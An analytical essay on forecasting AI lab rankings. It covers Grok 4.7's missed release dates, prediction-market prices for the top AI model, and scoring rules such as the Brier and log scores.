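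Forecasts of release dates are also prone to the *planning fallacy*, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979. People who plan a project tend to imagine it going as planned, and pay too little attention to how long similar projects took. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even when asked how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible, they estimated 49 days on average.

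AI companies have more reason than thesis writers to mislead people about their progress, because an early date can keep customers from switching to a rival and keep investors interested. A forecaster can correct for an optimistic date without knowing whether the optimism is deliberate, by comparing the lab's earlier promises with what happened.

### Musk's promise for Grok 4.7

In August 2026, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". This prediction is a good test case because it included both a deadline and a level of performance.

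The prediction had some basis. Artificial Analysis (2026) had scored Grok 4.6 at 61 on 12 August, two points behind Claude Opus 5 and one behind Fable 5. That was five points more than Grok 4.5 had scored little over a month earlier, and 23 more than Grok 4.3, which came out in April. Another five-point gain would have put Grok past Opus 5. Grok 4.7 was also larger, with 2.1 trillion parameters against 1.5 trillion. Musk had said in mid-August that the first phase of its training was complete and that training on SpaceX's data would follow, according to iProfesional's *Elon Musk anticipa que Grok 4.7 llegará en solo 10 días* (2026).

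A forecaster could have used the product formula that day to estimate xAI's chance of leading on 9 September, the end of Musk's range. Reasonable inputs might have been 40% for a release in time, since Grok 4.6 had been a few days late, 60% for a model good enough to beat Opus 5, and 50% for no rival being ahead. The last figure is lower than the hazard formula suggests because Axios had reported that the leading labs had stronger models waiting to be released. The product is 12%. Much more optimistic inputs of 70%, 80% and 60% give only 34%.

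On 2 September Musk said the model was ten days away, which meant 12 September according to IT之家's *马斯克预告Grok 4.7* (2026). xAI released it on 21 September, nine days late.

By then, the top score on the Artificial Analysis index had risen from 63 to 66. Fable 5.1 set the new score on 1 September, one day before Musk's original range began. Even if Grok 4.7 had been released on time, the top score would have been higher than the one Musk was talking about. In the version of the prediction that iProfesional quotes, Musk did say that Anthropic would probably release better models soon.

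SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports scores that can be used to check the performance claim. The table compares Grok 4.7 with Fable 5.1 and with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was OpenAI's best public model when the promise was made. The figures for office work are chess-style ratings.

| Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (long coding tasks) | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
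| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (office work) | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five of the seven tests and Fable 5.1 on three. If "current" meant the models available in August, Musk's claim was partly right, at least against OpenAI. If it meant the models available when Grok 4.7 came out, the claim was wrong by xAI's own figures. In its announcement, xAI called the model "highly competitive in its class", a much weaker claim than Musk's. Musk's narrower prediction, that no model would beat Grok 4.7 at real-world engineering, was more accurate. Grok 4.7 led clearly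 on the electrical engineering test, although xAI chose which tests to show.

The next day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which outperformed Fable 5.1 at a lower price (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). It scored 58 and ranked first of 212 models on Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. If Grok 4.7 had taken first place on its release day, it would have lost it a day later. Anthropic had recently called for a slower pace of development, and outside evaluators had tested Opus 5.5 before its release (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*), but the company still replaced its flagship after three weeks.

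That 58 isn't comparable with Grok 4.6's 61, because Artificial Analysis had begun replacing the tests in its index on 4 September. On the redesigned index of 27 October, Opus 5.5 still scored 58 and Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50, so xAI was at least eight points behind.

### What a missed date shows

Grok 4.7 was the second Grok model in a row to miss its target date. In late July, Musk said that Grok 4.6 would launch around 7 August (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*), but it came out on 12 August.

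| Date of promise | Model | Promised wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Grok 4.6 | 10 days | 15 days | 1.5 |
| About 12 August | Grok 4.7 | 21 to 28 days | 40 days | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| 2 September | Grok 4.7 | 10 days | 19 days | 1.9 |

The actual waits were 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as Musk had said. The students in the 1994 study took 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. Three promises about two models are a small sample, but correcting for the delay would already have been useful in August. Multiplying the middle of Musk's range by 1.5, the factor for Grok 4.6, gives a release around 18 September, three days before the true date, though some of that accuracy was luck.

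A short delay is much weaker evidence about whether the lab is catching up. Suppose that 60% of labs on their way to the frontier miss an announced date by a week or more, and that 70% of other labs do. The two figures can't be far apart, since nearly everyone in the industry is sometimes late. By Bayes' rule, a missed date lowers a 15% chance of catching up to 13%. A nine-day delay also adds only about a third of a month to the lab's lag on release day. The scores in the announcement deserve far more weight than its date.

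A long delay, unlike a short one, suggests that the lab is disappointed with its model. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model of that generation, in April 2025 while it was still in training, and had not released it a year later. A delay becomes worrying when it is long compared with the lab's usual delays, and more worrying if the lab stops mentioning the model.

The same caution applies when a lab meets its deadline. If a challenger launches a model one week before a question closes, in a month when no rival releases anything, the question may resolve Yes and the challenger may lose first place a few days later. The forecaster who said Yes deserves credit for anticipating the timing of releases, but the result is weak evidence that the challenger has become the strongest lab.

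### Better questions for short windows

The best argument for short questions, even though their outcomes depend so much on timing, is that they settle quickly, so forecasters can find out whether their probabilities are any good. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It proposes tournaments on intermediate milestones and monitoring more than once a year. A forecast about 2035 can't teach forecasters much before then, but monthly questions about six challengers produce 72 answers a year.

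The argument is right, but it applies less well to rare events. If a challenger has a 5% chance of leading at the end of a month, about one question in 20 will resolve Yes. A forecaster would need around 150 independent questions to tell reliably whether such events happen 5% or 10% of the time, and these questions aren't independent, since one strong release by Anthropic can settle all six in the same month. Forecasters learn more from questions with less certain answers. In August, for example, a forecaster would have learned more from asking whether Grok 4.7 would be out by 15 September than from asking whether it would lead.

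The table shows how different questions about xAI, all asked on 12 August, would have turned out.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will xAI lead the Artificial Analysis index on 15 September? | No |
| Will Grok 4.7 be out by 9 September? By 30 September? By 31 October? | No, Yes, Yes |
| On what date will Grok 4.7 come out? | 21 September |
| How many points behind the best rival will xAI be on 1 September? | 5, up from 2 on 12 August |

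The easiest improvement is to ask about several deadlines. A forecaster who has to write 40% for three months next to 41% for six will usually notice that they have barely accounted for the extra time. The outcomes also show whether a forecast failed because the event was late or because it never happened. But a single release settles all the questions, so three deadlines don't provide three independent tests of the forecaster's skill.

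A full distribution over dates gives more information, because readers can find the probability for any deadline, including ones the question writer didn't think of. On 12 August, for example, a forecaster could have given Grok 4.7 a 10% chance of being out by 2 September, 50% by 18 September and 90% by the end of October. The remaining 10% would cover later dates and the possibility that xAI would never release the model under that name. A full distribution takes more work to produce, though, and it needs a scoring rule that gives credit for being nearly right.

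Neither remedy measures ability. The most informative question for measuring it is how large the gap is, and the answer also shows progress that a yes-or-no question misses. After the four launches of July 2026, the answer to "Will anyone overtake Claude Fable 5 this month?" would have looked like a clear No, and only the gap would have shown how close its nearest rival had come. A forecast of the gap can still answer the original question, since the probability that the challenger leads is the probability that its gap is below zero.

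The gap jumps whenever a lab releases a model, as xAI's did on 1 September, and revisions of the index can move it too. Over a few weeks, a conditional question may isolate ability better: "If xAI releases Grok 4.7 by 31 October, will it score higher than Claude Opus 5 on the same version of the index?" The question is void if the model isn't out by then, so a delay can't decide it. A rival's new launch can't decide it either, because the comparison is with Claude Opus 5. A separate question can cover the release date. If the deadline is only weeks away, a forecaster who can ask only two questions should probably ask these two.

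## Scoring the forecasts

A *scoring rule* turns a probability forecast and its outcome into a number. The two most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. For the *Brier score* of a question with several possible winners, take the probability p of each one and subtract y, which is 1 for the actual winner and 0 for the others. Then square the differences and add them up:

Brier score = (p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + …

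A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. On a yes-or-no question, forecasters usually count only the "yes" term, so the worst score is 1. The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability of what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

A perfect forecast again scores 0, but the score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happened gets an infinitely bad score.

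### A 4% outsider wins

On 2 December 2025 Polymarket opened a market on which company would have Arena's top model at the end of March 2026. The table uses prices from a copy of the market's page, *Which company has the best AI model end of March?*, dating from no later than 12 January. The prices add up to 102.4%, so the table shows each one divided by 1.024 as a probability. The table omits five companies that were each below 1%.

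| Company | Price | Probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 79% | 77.1% | 0.595 |
| xAI | 10.3% | 10.1% | 0.010 |
| OpenAI | 5.5% | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| Anthropic (winner) | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.931 |
| DeepSeek | 3% | 2.9% | 0.001 |
| Alibaba | 1% | 1.0% | 0.000 |
| Brier score | | | 1.54 |

DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026) confirms that Polymarket and Kalshi both settled in Anthropic's favor after the check on 31 March. Stanford HAI also ranks Anthropic first that month, but its scores are weaker evidence because they come from the leaderboard with style control, while the contract used the one without it.

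The market's log score was 3.35. A forecaster who gave all eleven listed companies the same chance would have done better on both rules, with a Brier score of 0.91 and a log score of 2.40. If Google had won, the market's Brier score would have been 0.07 and its log score 0.26.

This result doesn't show that the market was badly calibrated. Prices are well calibrated if events priced at 4% happen about 4% of the time, and likewise for other prices. A 77% favorite should lose nearly one time in four, though a 3.5% outsider should win only about one time in 28. But this market makes a good example because its result was a surprise, and surprises are easy to find in a long list of markets. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba had a combined chance of 7.4%. If fifteen independent markets had the same prices, there would be a 69% chance that at least one went to an outsider from this group.

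The price may still have been a poor forecast. Traders had bet only about $254,000 by then, less than 2% of the eventual total, including $22,000 on the Anthropic contract. The decisive news also came later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and the model led Arena by the next day.

Correcting for the best-documented bias in such markets would have made the forecast less accurate. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. More than a month before settlement, prices tended to be too close to 50%, so favorites won more often than their prices implied and outsiders won less often. Le's average correction for Kalshi prices that far ahead multiplies the log-odds by 1.32, which would have raised Google from 79% to 85%. Le left out trades below 5 cents, so the results don't show whether 3.6% was a fair price for Anthropic.

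The log score also shows how much evidence one result provides. A forecaster who had given Anthropic 15% would have scored 1.90, which is 1.45 better than the market. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this forecaster's probabilities were better than the market's rise by a factor of e^1.45, or about 4.3. That is useful evidence if someone picked the forecaster in advance, but much weaker evidence if someone searched in April for a person who had been right.

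### What a forecast has to beat

A score means little until it is compared with that of a simple baseline. The *Brier skill score* is one minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the baseline's, so a positive value means the forecaster beat the baseline. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the base rate as its baseline, but forecasts about labs have two other obvious baselines, persistence and the market price.

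A *persistence forecast* predicts that today's ranking will hold at the deadline. A rough version picks the previous month's winner. In DeFi Rate's list of Polymarket results from August 2025 to October 2026, this would have been right in 12 of 14 months. Google won through January, Anthropic from February to September, and Google again in October. Picking the winner from three months earlier would have been right in 8 of 12 cases.

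A persistence forecast should also come with a probability. A forecaster who gave last month's winner a 100% chance of winning again would have averaged a Brier score of 0.14, with an infinitely bad log score. Giving it 86% each time would have averaged a Brier score of 0.12. That 86% comes from the same months it is scored on, so a forecaster working at the time would have done slightly worse.

Anthropic won eight of the fifteen months, Google won seven, and no other lab won any. A record of 0 in 15 doesn't justify a forecast of 0%. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 17, or about 6%. This base rate doesn't account for the current ranking, so although 6% is a reasonable starting point for OpenAI, it is much too high for Mistral.

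The market price is usually the hardest baseline to beat, because traders know the ranking and the base rate and follow the news. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend measuring a forecaster's edge over the crowd, since anyone can match the crowd by copying it. The comparison has to use the price from the moment of the forecast. The table scores the Anthropic contract for March as a yes-or-no question at four moments. The third price comes from PolyPulse's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of March 2026?* (2026) and the last from Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?*

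| Date of price | Anthropic | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around New Year | 3.6% | 0.93 | 3.32 |
| Start of March | 54% | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 13 March | 89.1% | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Just before settlement | 99.5% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A forecaster who gave Anthropic 85% on 13 March would have a good Brier score of 0.02 but do worse than the market. At the start of March, however, the market did worse than persistence. Anthropic had won in February, so a persistence forecast of 86% would have scored 0.02, against the market's 0.21.

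October is harder to judge, because how much foresight the market showed depends on the baseline. 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, reported Polymarket prices on 13 October of 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic and 3.5% for Meta. Google won, so the market scored about 0.14 across all the companies. A persistence forecast based on the September result would have picked Anthropic, which had won eight months in a row. But Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, had written on 8 October that Google was leading Arena, so a persistence forecast based on that ranking would have picked Google too.

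### High hit rates without skill

Polymarket's March market named eleven companies. A forecaster who answered No for all of them would have been right about ten, a hit rate of 91%, and could have repeated this every month. A forecaster who said each month that Meta, xAI and OpenAI would not win would have been right 45 times out of 45 by October 2026, without knowing which of the three was gaining on the leaders.

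Websites that track prediction markets can make hit rates look even better. Polyguana's *Will Anthropic have the top AI model on February 28?* counts a 2025 contract as a correct forecast by the crowd because the price of No was 99.95% just before settlement, when traders could already see the answer on the leaderboard.

Hit rates also don't reward honest probabilities. A forecaster who says 1% and one who says 49% both get a hit if the event doesn't happen. The Brier score avoids this problem. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p,

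expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is unavoidable, and the first is zero only if p equals q. For an event with a 10% chance, a forecast of 10% scores 0.09 on average, while a forecast of 0% scores 0.10. A scoring rule is called *proper* if forecasting the true probability gives the best average score. The log score is also proper.

The small difference between 0.09 and 0.10 reflects a weakness of the Brier score for questions about challengers. If events have a 5% chance, a forecaster who always says 5% averages 0.0475, so perfect foresight can lower the score by only that much. When the chance is 50%, it can lower the score by 0.25. Paleka and colleagues show that a forecaster with perfect foresight about rare events can therefore rank below one who is only somewhat better than average on coin-flip questions. Average scores are comparable only if the forecasters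 answered the same questions.

The log score is more sensitive to rare events than the Brier score. If a challenger wins, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a log score of 4.6 and one who gave it 5% gets 3.0, while their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.90. But a single wrongly settled question can ruin a good forecaster's log score.

A forecast can also be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals, where a forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict the winner. The same is true of giving each of eleven AI companies a one-in-eleven chance every month. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting calibration together with both scores.

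### One release settles many questions

Claude Opus 4.6, in one of its two versions, won Kalshi's monthly market every month from February to June 2026. Polymarket had at least eleven company contracts for March. It also ran a version of the market with style control on, according to Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of March?*, and another market on the third-best model. Someone who guessed correctly in January that Anthropic's next model would be the best could have collected dozens of correct answers from that one guess. The release of Opus 4.6 also explains three of the four failures of the three-month persistence forecast.

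Election forecasts have the same problem on a larger scale. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored forecasts of 56 state and district contests in the 2024 US presidential election. Polymarket's forecasts had an average score of 0.040, and those from *The Economist*'s poll-based model had an average of 0.046. But an error in the national polls would have affected many of the contests at once, and scoring each contest every day doesn't add independent evidence.

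Dependence between questions also rewards gambling. Paleka and colleagues point out that when a contest's questions all depend on the same hidden event, the best way to finish first is often to pick one outcome of that event and answer every question as if it were certain. An honest forecaster who spreads probability across the outcomes will usually finish behind a gambler who guessed right. The winner of one 2022 contest admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning. The top forecaster in a ranking of AI forecasters may therefore be there because of one bold guess about one lab.

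Monthly forecasts are less dependent on each other if the forecaster makes each one at the start of its month, after seeing the latest ranking. For example, someone forecasting March on 1 March would already know that Opus 4.6 had been released in February, which someone who forecast all of 2026 on New Year's Day would not have expected.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster can tell safe months from risky ones and the baseline can't. Let d be the distance between the forecaster's probabilities and the baseline's, and v the average of p(1 − p) over the forecaster's probabilities. If those probabilities are correct, the forecaster's Brier score is better by d² per question on average, while luck makes that advantage vary from question to question with a variance of 4d²v. The usual formula for sample size then gives

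number of independent questions ≈ 25 × v / d²

This allows a 5% chance of mistaking luck for skill and a 20% chance of missing real skill.

| Question | Baseline says | Forecaster says, correctly | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will last month's winner win again? | 86% | 95% or 77% | 350 |
| Will this challenger lead? | 5% | 1% or 9% | 720 |
| An even question | 50% | 70% or 30% | 130 |
| An even question, with more skill | 50% | 80% or 20% | 45 |

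The first kind of question comes up once a month, so 350 of them would take 29 years. Questions about six challengers come up 72 times a year, but the six answers in each month are linked. If the forecaster's results within a group of m questions have a correlation of ρ, then

independent equivalent = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation is 0.5, which is only a guess, 72 questions a year are worth about 21 independent ones, and reaching 720 would take 34 years. Questions with roughly even odds are much more efficient. At the same 21 a year, detecting the forecaster in the third row would take about six years, and detecting the one in the fourth would take about two.

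*Winning by Peeking* (2026) checked the calibration of 178 settled Polymarket contracts. Among the 160 priced at 55% or less, the prices implied about 60 Yes results, but there were only 50. That fits the known tendency of prices to overstate outsiders' chances, but the paper calls 178 markets "too few to establish it". The shortfall of ten is only about 1.6 standard deviations, even if all the contracts were independent.

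### Questions that can settle early

A question such as "Will xAI lead at any time this year?" can settle as Yes in March, but it can't settle as No until the year is over. Scoring only the settled questions before then makes it look as if nearly every question ends in Yes. By April 2026, Kalshi's any-time contract for the year had settled as Yes for Google and Anthropic, and it could not yet have settled as No for any other company.

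Suppose forecasters answer 100 such questions about labs that each have a 5% chance per month of taking the lead. The correct probability for the year is 46%. After six months, about 26 questions have settled, all as Yes. An enthusiast who said 90% for every lab has a Brier score of 0.01 on these, and an accurate forecaster who said 46% has 0.29. By the end of the year, 46 have settled as Yes and 54 as No. The enthusiast now scores 0.44 and the accurate forecaster 0.25.

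The remedy is to score a question only after its original deadline, even if the answer has been known for months. Paleka and colleagues similarly say that a test using past questions should include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. They found that anyone who knew the questions had already settled could easily answer at least 3.8% of them in one published test set and at least 10% in another.

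### Scoring dates and gaps

The *continuous ranked probability score* applies to a full distribution over release dates. It adds up the Brier scores for "Will it be out by this day?" across all days. The result is in days, and for a single-date forecast it equals the number of days by which the forecast was wrong.

The last section's example forecast for Grok 4.7 gave a 10% chance of release by 2 September, 50% by 18 September and 90% by the end of October. The model came out on 21 September, so the Brier scores for those deadlines are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01. Joining the three points with straight lines and adding up the Brier scores for every day between the first and last deadlines gives a total of about six days. The midpoint of Musk's range of three to four weeks was off by more than 15 days. The example forecast was made with hindsight as an illustration, so its good score isn't evidence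 of skill.

The same rule can score a forecast of the gap between two labs, and the score is in points. xAI was 2 points behind its best rival on 12 August and 5 points behind on 1 September. The table shows scores for four forecasts of the September gap that someone might have made in August. "Give or take" means one standard deviation of a bell curve.

| Forecast | Score (points) |
|---|---|
| Exactly 2 (no change) | 3.0 |
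| 2, give or take 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 3, give or take 2 | 1.2 |
| 2, give or take 10 | 2.7 |

The rule penalizes the second forecast for being overconfident and the fourth for being too vague. The question "Will xAI lead on 1 September?" would have distinguished these forecasts much less clearly, since the first three all imply that a lead is unlikely.

### Published track records

The annual State of AI Report makes predictions and grades them a year later. According to Benaich, its successes include predicting that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1, as DeepSeek-R1 did. R1 led only narrowly in the scores that State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites, with 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on a mathematics contest, 97.3% to 96.4% on another mathematics test, and 49.2% to 48.9% on software engineering. On the ECI, o1 stayed about three points ahead, so the prediction would have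 failed if it had been scored on general ability.

The report's 2025 edition also predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the US-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard such as Arena or the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-2026, according to State of AI, Chinese models had reached Arena's top five but none had taken and held first place. In October, Benaich described the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The prediction looks like a miss. These predictions don't include probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. Even with probabilities, one or two predictions a year about lab rankings would be far too few for a meaningful score.

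商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported in August on a Kalshi contract about which company will lead the coding ranking of LiveBench, a benchmark site, on 31 December. Traders put Anthropic at almost 60%. An expert panel of eight gave it a median of 35%, slightly below OpenAI's 36.7%, though the article leaves unclear whether the panelists are people or AI models. On Anthropic's contract, the traders will score 0.16 and the panel 0.42 if Anthropic leads, or 0.36 and 0.12 if it doesn't. Neither result would be strong evidence of who forecasts better in general.

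No one appears to have published a score for Metaculus, a large forecasting site without real-money betting, or for panels of human experts on a series of questions about which lab will lead. Metaculus has a good general record, but that record mostly covers other subjects.

Studies of the betting markets have a similar gap. Le sorted Kalshi's contracts into sports, politics, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment, with no category for technology. The biases differ so much between these subjects that none of the results can safely be applied to AI. A week before settlement, for example, political prices were much too close to 50%, while sports prices were nearly right.

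Asterisk (2026) examined 5,703 settled prediction markets on potentially useful subjects. Heavier trading went with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, so heavy trading in a monthly contract is not a sign of accuracy. Accuracy improved until early 2025 but has not improved since. The article dismisses the markets on leading AI labs as too poor to inform decisions, because they cover short periods and rely on Arena's votes. Both objections concern the choice of questions, and the article gives no separate accuracy figure for these markets. Its author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with prediction markets.

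News reports mention too few prices to make up for the lack of a full record. Four of these prices were for a clear favorite: OpenAI at 73% in mid-August 2025, Google at 79% around New Year, Anthropic at 54% at the start of March and Google at 70% in October. If the prices were right, about 2.8 of these favorites should have won on average, and two did. But two of the prices come from the same market, and DeFi Rate mentioned the 73% peak because it didn't last. A usable record would need every company's price on the same day of each month, and nobody seems to have published one.
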